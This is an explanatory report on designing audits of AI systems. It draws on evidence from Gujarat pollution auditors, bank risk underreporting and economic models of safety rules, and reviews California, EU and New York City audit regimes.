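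The strongest evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files an inaccurate report.

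Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat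 readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings, which suggests that auditors who invent readings choose ones that pass without looking too good.

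| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | Central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Known chance of a repeat reading | None | 20% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings above the limit that the auditor reported as such | About 35% | About 86% |

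The last row, which corresponds to the detection rate in the earlier sections, is a rough calculation from the published averages. It assumes that auditors never wrongly reported a clean plant as dirty. If a regulator audited every firm and imposed a $100 million fine on each violator it caught, a violator would expect to pay about $35 million under the old system and $86 million under the new one. Only the second amount would deter a firm that saved $50 million by breaking the rule.

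Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the fund paid them, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest people. Honest work also wasn't especially profitable under the new system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than before, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

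### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new system than at plants in the other group. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, was about 200 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

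The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cut pollution were mainly the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect on pollution, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

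The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat readings would have to discourage false reports more than a reputation for leniency encouraged them. The accuracy bonus does seem to have helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the bonus wasn't assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the increase.

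The new system resembled the Vigilant Incentives that Bova et al. propose, but also penalised exaggeration. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they call both numbers tentative. Two years may also be too short to show whether plants and auditors would eventually learn to bribe the people repeating the readings.

### Banks that measure their own risk

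Gujarat's auditors worked for a separate firm, but large banks calculate some of their own risks, and regulators use the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. Holding capital is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting low risk. If it then fails, much of the cost can fall on the rest of the economy.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported its value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it could lose by trading. A bank that reports a 99% value-at-risk of $10 million is predicting that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Reckless banks should report larger figures than cautious ones, but their losses should exceed those figures no more often. Losses that exceed the reported figure more often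 than predicted therefore suggest that the figure was too low.

An accurate bank would have about 0.63 such days per quarter. The sample average was close to that, at 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Falling markets explain part of the increase. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more of these days in the next quarter, after controlling for differences between banks and market-wide shocks. The link was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, so reported risk was least reliable when a bank failure would have done the most damage to others.

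Regulators did punish banks for underestimating their risk. A bank whose losses exceeded its own estimate on five or more days in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. But banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many such days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues think that a bank past the threshold had less reason to be honest because it had already incurred most of the penalty for being caught. The evidence is indirect, since no bank admitted to misreporting and some may just have had bad models, but it is hard to see why a bank's model would suddenly get worse at a regulatory threshold.

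Bank loans show a similar pattern. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German data to study rules that tied capital requirements to banks' own estimates of credit risk. Banks systematically underreported the risk, especially when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Large banks gained from the new rules at the expense of smaller ones. A regulator that lets AI developers estimate their own risk might likewise favour those with the staff to produce sophisticated estimates.

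### How much of this applies to AI?

The incentives carry over more easily than the methods for catching people who respond to them badly.

| | Factories in Gujarat | Bank trading | Tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | A formula linking reported risk to capital | Often no agreed limit |
| Who supplies the figure | An auditor the plant hires | The bank | The developer, or an auditor it hires |
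| How to spot a false figure | Repeat the reading | Compare it with daily losses | Repeat the test, if the method is clear enough |

A second auditor can check a face-recognition vendor's error rate by running the same photographs through the same version of the software. A claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon is much harder to check, because two honest testers may disagree if one gave the model better tools or more attempts. If a government paid testers extra for matching a second tester's result, as in the Gujarat experiment, the more skilful tester might lose the bonus. Random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund don't require an agreed measurement, so a government could introduce them sooner.

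A developer also has the kind of freedom that banks used to underreport risk. It can make a model look safer through its choice of which tests to run, how long to try and what help to give the model. The bank studies could detect underreporting only because they could compare the banks' estimates with regular losses from markets and borrowers. Catastrophic harm from AI offers no such regular comparison, so a falsely low estimate could go unnoticed for years. The bank evidence is therefore a stronger warning for catastrophic harm than for local harm, where victims' complaints provide some feedback.

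Under both audit systems, Gujarat's plants also knew when their auditor would visit and could run their pollution-control equipment just for that day. A developer could give the auditor a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells or uses internally. Repeating the same announced test would miss the difference, so the second check has to cover the version people use.

Another difference is that there are few advanced AI developers. Hundreds of plants shared a few dozen audit firms, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. An auditor of advanced AI may have only a handful of possible clients and need months to understand each one. Duflo and colleagues accept that where learning about a client is expensive, assignments longer than a year may be better. But Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient towards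 firms they had inspected before. The evidence on forcing auditors to rotate is mixed, because a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the client.

### Who should choose the auditors, and who should test the models?

Raji and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that companies shouldn't choose or directly pay their AI auditors. A regulator or an accreditation body could choose them, or a central fund could pay them. They also recommend a board to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. This board could discipline bad auditors, decide whether they must rotate and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues cite one study which found that the accounting board's inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

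When HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of the company's assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Job applicants, who would be harmed by a bad system, had no say in how the audit was done or who could read it. Raji and colleagues want every audit to produce a report for a central register, with at least a summary available to the public or to people the register approves.

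Evidence from other industries supports training and accrediting private auditors over strict government licensing. Studies of licensing in accounting, dentistry and teaching found little or no consistent improvement in quality, and licensing reduces the number of people who can do the work. The evidence for training is stronger. In one study of food safety, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the rules 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

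Public bodies can also do the testing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, to work out when they should. It scores each industry on four factors: how much harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain its risks are, how expensive it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies generally did more of the work in industries that scored high on these factors and had few large companies. In aviation, public bodies help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. These devices could do less harm, and there are far too many for officials to test each one.

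Applying this to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the testers need access to a model's inner workings or other sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management, most of its security, and its scores on standard tests that need only ordinary access. They would let companies choose their auditors only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Few tests of AI's effects on outsiders currently meet both conditions.

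Direct testing needs a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimate that American public bodies employ about 1,800 people on audits in aviation and 1,200 on audits of medical devices, compared with fewer than 30 for radio devices or company accounts. A country like the United States would need hundreds for advanced AI, many of them technical specialists. These estimates are rough, and the comparison shows what governments have chosen to do without measuring whether the audits work. In Gujarat, for example, the court turned to private auditors when public inspections seemed to be failing.

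The experiment there tested a third arrangement, in which private auditors do the work but someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them. For diffuse harm, this looks better than relying on officials or on auditors hired by the company. Officials may not have time to test every product, and company-hired auditors answer to almost nobody, because the victims don't know they have been harmed.

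### California's laws and the White House accord

Two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, together cover the registration and independence of AI auditors. They don't require audits, but a company that is audited gains a legal benefit.

Registration is worthwhile because it gives the state a list from which it could remove bad auditors. But Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could stay with a plant and threatened to strike them off, and they still falsely reported 29% of the readings as legal. The threat was weak because hardly anyone checked their work. Independence rules would address the main fault only if they stopped companies from choosing and paying their auditors, and even then somebody would have to repeat some of the audits to check them.

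About 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a typical year, although the law required one, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. A voluntary scheme would presumably miss even more of the companies that most need an audit. Illinois has chosen compulsory audits.

The legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to them. Suppose the benefit is worth $20 million to a developer, and a strict auditor would demand a $30 million precaution. The developer won't hire the strict auditor. If it can find a lenient one, it gets the benefit for the price of the audit and leaves outsiders as exposed as before. If the benefit also makes the developer harder to sue, outsiders are worse off than before, particularly those who suffer local harms. The benefit is much easier to justify if the state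 assigns the auditor.

The state's rules on auditors also include the governor's Executive Order N-9-26. Such orders normally direct state agencies rather than private companies, and a later governor can withdraw them, so they are a weak basis for an auditor's independence.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor could still find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But in Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those that had reason to fear losing their electricity, and a company that ignores its auditor under the accord faces no comparable penalty.

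The six companies could fix part of this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests. With only six possible clients, an auditor would soon audit the same company again, so the body would also need to protect auditors from losing work after an unwelcome finding.

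## How should harm to users and other identifiable people be audited?

Regulators can leave the most to markets and courts when harm is local, because the victims usually know that something went wrong and an investigator can trace it to one system. In the earlier example, the best audit rate was zero when 80% of victims recovered their losses, but 60% when only 20% did. Victims of AI harm may rarely recover their losses, even when they are easy to identify.

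### Why victims may not recover their losses

Suppose a clinic uses software that summarises physicians' notes. One summary leaves out an allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction. She knows who treated her, but she can't tell whether the mistake came from the language model, the company that adapted it for clinics, or the physician who didn't check the summary. The firms may not know either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users best understand what they need from a system but may not know about weaknesses that developers found earlier, so nobody has complete information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that uses the term "accountability horizon" for firms' limited view of the supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with.

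If the patient's claim is worth $50,000 and an expert analysis of the software costs $80,000, few lawyers would take the case. One audit could supply evidence for every patient the software has harmed, and an auditor with legal powers can obtain records that a patient would struggle to get.

Buyers also find it hard to judge quality. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a physician or lawyer, who pays for an AI tool and decides whether to check its output. The expert can't see how much the developer spends on accuracy. If the expert alone is liable for harm to clients, she has good reason to check the output, but the developer gains nothing from making the tool more accurate. Making the developer liable instead leads it to invest in accuracy but gives the expert less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making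 the expert liable can be better only if it gets her to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to need no checking.

They contrast this with a 2005 result by Hay and Spier that making users solely liable is enough when everyone can see how much a manufacturer invests in safety and users can afford to pay damages. An audit that published a tool's accuracy would move the AI market closer to that situation, so buyers' choices could partly replace developer liability. This is an inference from the two results, and it assumes that the buyer pays for the harm. A police force that never compensates the people it wrongly detains, for example, has little reason to consider the audit when choosing a tool.

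Finally, firms can pass the cost of harm to each other. Darapaneni and colleagues note that contracts divide losses between an AI system's supplier and the company that uses it, but don't protect the person harmed. The employee who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. An auditor might therefore have to examine several firms, and a rule for one firm can change what the others do.

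### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for one or both firms. The developer then builds in some safety, and the downstream firm adds more. The firms share the revenue, which rises with safety because customers value it.

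In the simplest version, let x be the safety that the developer builds in and y the safety that the downstream firm adds. The finished product's safety is x + y. If the firms share revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits are

developer's profit = ½(x + y) − x²

downstream firm's profit = ½(x + y) − y²

Because cost rises with the square of the safety added, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a rule, the downstream firm stops when another unit of safety would cost more than the half-unit of revenue it brings in. This happens at y = 0.25, however much safety the developer has added. The developer faces the same calculation and also stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50.

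Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.40. The product's safety is already 0.50, and the rule lowers it to 0.40. The developer can now build in no safety at all, because the downstream firm will have to bring the product up to 0.40 by itself. The developer's share of revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending on safety, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The downstream firm still makes a small profit and stays in business.

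The developer couldn't have gained this way before the rule, because the downstream firm would have added only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would have fallen to 0.125, less than the profit it was already making. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up most of the difference.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to other floors.

| Floor on the developer | Floor on the downstream firm | Developer builds in | Downstream firm adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
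|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the downstream firm alone has no effect below 0.375, makes the product less safe between 0.375 and 0.50, and makes it safer above 0.50. A strict floor produces a safe product, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the downstream firm in the market and leaves it with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive that firm out.

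With floors on both firms, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did without regulation. The floors let each firm rely on the other. An agreement couldn't have done this, because once the developer had invested, the downstream firm would have done better by adding only 0.25.

The backfiring doesn't depend on these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs in the model are quadratic (like the squares above) and firms would voluntarily invest in both safety and performance, some weak floor on the downstream firm backfires. In simulations, this still happened when the firms negotiated how to share revenue. The harmful range is narrower when the developer gets less of the revenue. If its share were a fifth, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would backfire. A floor on the developer alone never backfires.

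A weak rule can backfire by displacing safety investment that firms would have made voluntarily, but firms don't invest voluntarily if customers pay nothing for safety. Backfiring is therefore mainly a danger when the harm falls on users, or when courts make firms pay for harm to others. A rule protecting people whom the police might wrongly detain is less likely to backfire, because the police force buying the system wasn't paying much for their safety.

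### Whom to audit

A regulator that audited only the downstream firm in the example would find that the firm complied with the rule. To find out that the product had become less safe, an auditor would have to compare the developer's model before and after the rule, or measure how often the finished product harmed people. The danger of a rule reducing safety is greatest when the standard requires what most firms already do, because the required minimum is then close to the unregulated level.

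If the regulator audits both the model developer and the downstream firm, the auditors should examine different things at each. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer uses clinical-notes software as an example. The developer makes choices about training, general testing and safeguards, while the medical software company decides how to validate the product with clinical data, when a human should review its output and how to monitor errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product. Others arise only when a firm connects the model to particular tools, and the developer can't fully anticipate them. One audit of the developer can serve hundreds of downstream products, so its cost per product is low.

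Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits are better than liability. The model also assumes that the downstream firm can always make up for missing safety. Laufer acknowledges that this firm may not be able to find weaknesses it inherited from the developer's AI model. The downstream firm can also damage safeguards while adapting the AI model, which the formulas don't account for. Both are reasons to test the finished product as well as the AI model.

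### What happens when downstream firms compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It considers a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine. The developer isn't directly liable, but it can charge agencies more for a safer model.

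Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because it keeps only part of what its safer model is worth to the agencies. More competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which in some markets leads them to invest less in safety.

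Suppose each agency wants its product to have a safety level of 100, and the developer's model provides 30, so the agency adds 70. Requiring the agency's product to reach 80 changes nothing, while requiring 120 raises its safety to at least 120. If the developer must instead provide at least 50, the agency cuts its own contribution to 50, and the product's safety stays at 100. Auditing only the developer can therefore shift work from the agencies to the developer without making users safer, unless the standard exceeds the safety level the agencies already want. It may still save money, because one improvement by the developer replaces the same work at every agency.

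Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences in how the two papers model costs, competition and bargaining. The formulas also show a more specific reason. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firm always raises the product to the level of safety it wants, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm adds a fixed amount of safety unless a rule forces it to add more. Neither paper tests which model is closer to how real firms behave. A regulator could check whether downstream firms made up the difference, without being told to, when a developer released a less safe version of its model. If they did, weak rules are probably harmless.

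Tsoy finds that tougher audits and larger fines increase safety but reduce profits, so firms might stop using AI or the developer might leave the market. These losses matter, but the paper's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents cause to consumers. Its finding that agencies can invest too much in safety therefore doesn't show that their customers would be better off with less. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so it is more useful for ordinary errors that harm identifiable people.

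### Vendors that choose how much an auditor can see

Both models assume that the regulator can see whether a firm meets the standard. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), the vendor of an AI system chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, knowing that evidence of a fault could help it recover some of its losses.

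The vendor provides only as much documentation and access as customers or regulators require, because providing more costs money and makes it more likely that someone will find a fault and penalise the vendor. If the customer has built its operations around the system and can't easily switch, its complaints have less effect, so it monitors less. The vendor then has less reason to prevent harm, even though its paperwork is complete.

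In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating it is best for society. If the customer would find it hard to switch vendors and there is no independent audit, the chance falls only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. Under the paper's formula, a strong enough audit would eliminate the harm even if switching stayed hard. These numbers are only illustrative. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit the vendor controls adds very little.

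Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm also give the vendor reasons to be careful that don't depend on what it chooses to disclose. Both suit local harm because its victims can report an incident or bring a claim. The customer's own monitoring is less reliable when the harm falls on strangers, so independent access matters more then.

### Who checks high-risk systems in the European Union

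The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Providers can assess some systems themselves, but others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the work.

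| High-risk system | Who does the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow EU-recognised technical standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where those standards are missing or the provider follows them only in part | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as credit scoring, marking exams and recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
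| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the outside body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Without it, the duties for the listed uses would have begun six days later. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

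A provider that assesses itself checks its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and registers most types of system in an EU database. If an outside body does the assessment, it reviews the same material, can ask for access to training data, and issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the listed uses. The provider normally chooses and pays this body, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. When the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the outside assessment instead. But a vendor of police face recognition can avoid an outside assessment if it fully follows the standards.

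A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a downstream firm that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. It also argues that a downstream firm shouldn't be responsible for parts it can't control just because it is named as the system's owner. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, mostly to document their models and inform the firms that build on them, with stricter rules for the most capable models. For ordinary local harm, the safety requirements therefore fall mainly on the provider of the finished product. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, this arrangement can backfire if the requirements are weak.

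### Does self-assessment suit local harm?

The provider knows its system better than an outsider does, and complaints can show where its self-assessment was wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems are on the market, an outside assessment costs €100,000, and 50 systems attract serious complaints. Assessing every system would cost €100 million, while assessing only those 50 would cost €5 million. The Act supports this approach by requiring providers to report serious incidents and letting national authorities inspect their documentation. If a provider signed a false declaration, that declaration is also evidence against it.

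The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims another way to hold companies to account. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, including software and components, and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. In the clinic example, the patient could sue the developer of a defective model as well as the company that built it into the product. She would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although a court can order a company to disclose evidence.

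The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not a refused loan, a failed exam or a night in police custody. Victims of those harms have to rely on other laws, and many would have to show who was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to show, through disclosure and presumptions in the victim's favour, but withdrew it in October 2025. So the law relies most on self-assessment for decisions about credit, education and jobs, where victims have the weakest claims.

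Affected people may also fail to notice the harm. The Act says people must be told when a high-risk system on its list helps make a decision about them, but a rejected borrower who knows software was involved still can't tell whether it made a mistake. Bias in hiring is even harder to notice, because it appears only in statistics about groups of applicants. And evidence from banks suggests firms understate their own risk when they gain by doing so.

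Self-assessment is therefore reasonable when victims can recognise the harm and have a practical way to claim compensation. For credit scoring and similar decisions, self-assessment needs to be backed by random checks by auditors whom the provider doesn't choose. Suppose a provider would save €2 million by skipping a precaution and falsely declaring that its system complies, nobody would sue, and an audit has a 50% chance of finding the problem. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a provider's duties. If the authority always imposed the maximum, and that maximum was €15 million, it would have to check about 27% of such providers to deter them. For companies with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so it would only have to check just over 1%.

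For small companies, the maximum is whichever of the two amounts is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can't be fined more than €300,000, so it would gain from a false declaration even if it were certain to be audited. The authority could threaten to take the system off the market, as with other firms that fines can't deter.

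## How should small harms spread over many people be audited?

Suppose a hiring tool advances 10% of the men who apply for a job to an interview and 9% of equally qualified women. If 13,500 women apply, 1,215 of them advance instead of 1,350. Because of the tool, 135 women miss an interview, but nobody can tell which of the 12,285 rejected women they are. Each woman's chance of an interview is one percentage point lower, which is too little to notice or sue over.

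A woman learns almost nothing about whether the tool is biased from her own rejection, because a fair tool would also have rejected 90% of the women. If she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the tool was biased, one rejection should raise that to 50.3%. Twenty rejections in a row from the same tool would raise it only to 55.5%.

Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports start with an event that someone recognises as harmful. When small harms are spread over many job applicants, no single rejection is such an event, so the employer has nothing to report and expects to pay nothing in damages. An auditor therefore has to examine outcomes across the population of applicants rather than individual cases.

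### How many people does an auditor have to examine?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of two groups that a tool selects. A standard approximation for the number of people an auditor needs from each group is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists.

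| Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's | Applicants needed from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9 | 13,500 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.8 | 17,300 |

The same numbers apply to a bank that approves loans at these rates. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The third column is the impact ratio. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the opening example passes with a ratio of 0.9, although its bias is real. The rule can also flag a fair tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ratio with an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The ratio is exactly 0.8, but a fair tool would produce a gap at least that large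 about 18% of the time by chance.

Gaps that affect small groups are even harder to find. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, and the tool selects 8% of them and 10% of a much larger group, the auditor needs about 75,000 applications to have the same chance of finding the gap. Few employers receive that many, so an auditor may have to combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. But combined records can hide how any one employer uses the tool. One may interview everyone in the top half of the scores, and another only the top 5%.

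### Four methods and the access they need

| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Compares results for different groups | Records of decisions, and each person's sex, race or other trait |
| Test accounts or applications | Submits profiles that differ in one trait and compares the results | The product that the public uses, or a copy of the software |
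| Platform data | Draws a sample of what real users saw or did | A legal right to the company's data, or its consent |
| Randomised comparison | Gives random groups of users different versions and compares them | The company's help in changing its system |

Outcome statistics show what happened to people, but not what caused a gap between groups. Men and women who apply for the same job may differ in experience, for example, and the auditor has to decide which differences justify a gap.

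An auditor who can run a hiring tool directly can test it by submitting the same CV twice with only the name changed. If the tool gives a score, a few hundred pairs may reveal a difference that would take thousands of real applicants to find. But this test misses indirect bias. A tool that marks down career breaks treats both copies alike, even if women take more career breaks. Test accounts on a social media platform are also limited because a few hundred scripted accounts don't behave like millions of people.

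Platform data come from real users, but the auditor depends on the company to provide the data. Burnat and Davidson cite research that found that limits on automated data collection by X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta prevent outsiders from checking parts of their platforms.

A randomised comparison is the best way to show that a system caused a change, since chance decides who gets which version. It can still miss harm to people outside the experiment. If a search engine shows half its users AI summaries instead of links, newspapers may lose income and cut staff. Readers in both halves then get worse news, so comparing the halves would show no difference. Randomising whole regions would help, though news crosses regional borders.

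### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried auditing with outcome statistics. In July 2023 it became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The requirement, Local Law 144, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year an independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the calculation uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

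New York City's law on automated employment decision tools doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad audit result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms this and adds that the city doesn't approve auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but the employer or vendor still hires it. The law relies on publicity to change employers' behavior, on the theory that job seekers will avoid biased employers and so lead employers to choose fairer tools.

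Very few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen appeared in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found reports from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though the law may not cover some of that software. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

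These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one of them would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a survey for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer saying it didn't need one. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

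Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 gives a plaintiff evidence that would be missing if the employer posted no audit. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. In the reports that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Selective publication is the most likely explanation, but *Null Compliance* could not prove it. Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger collection and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

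### What the published audits measured

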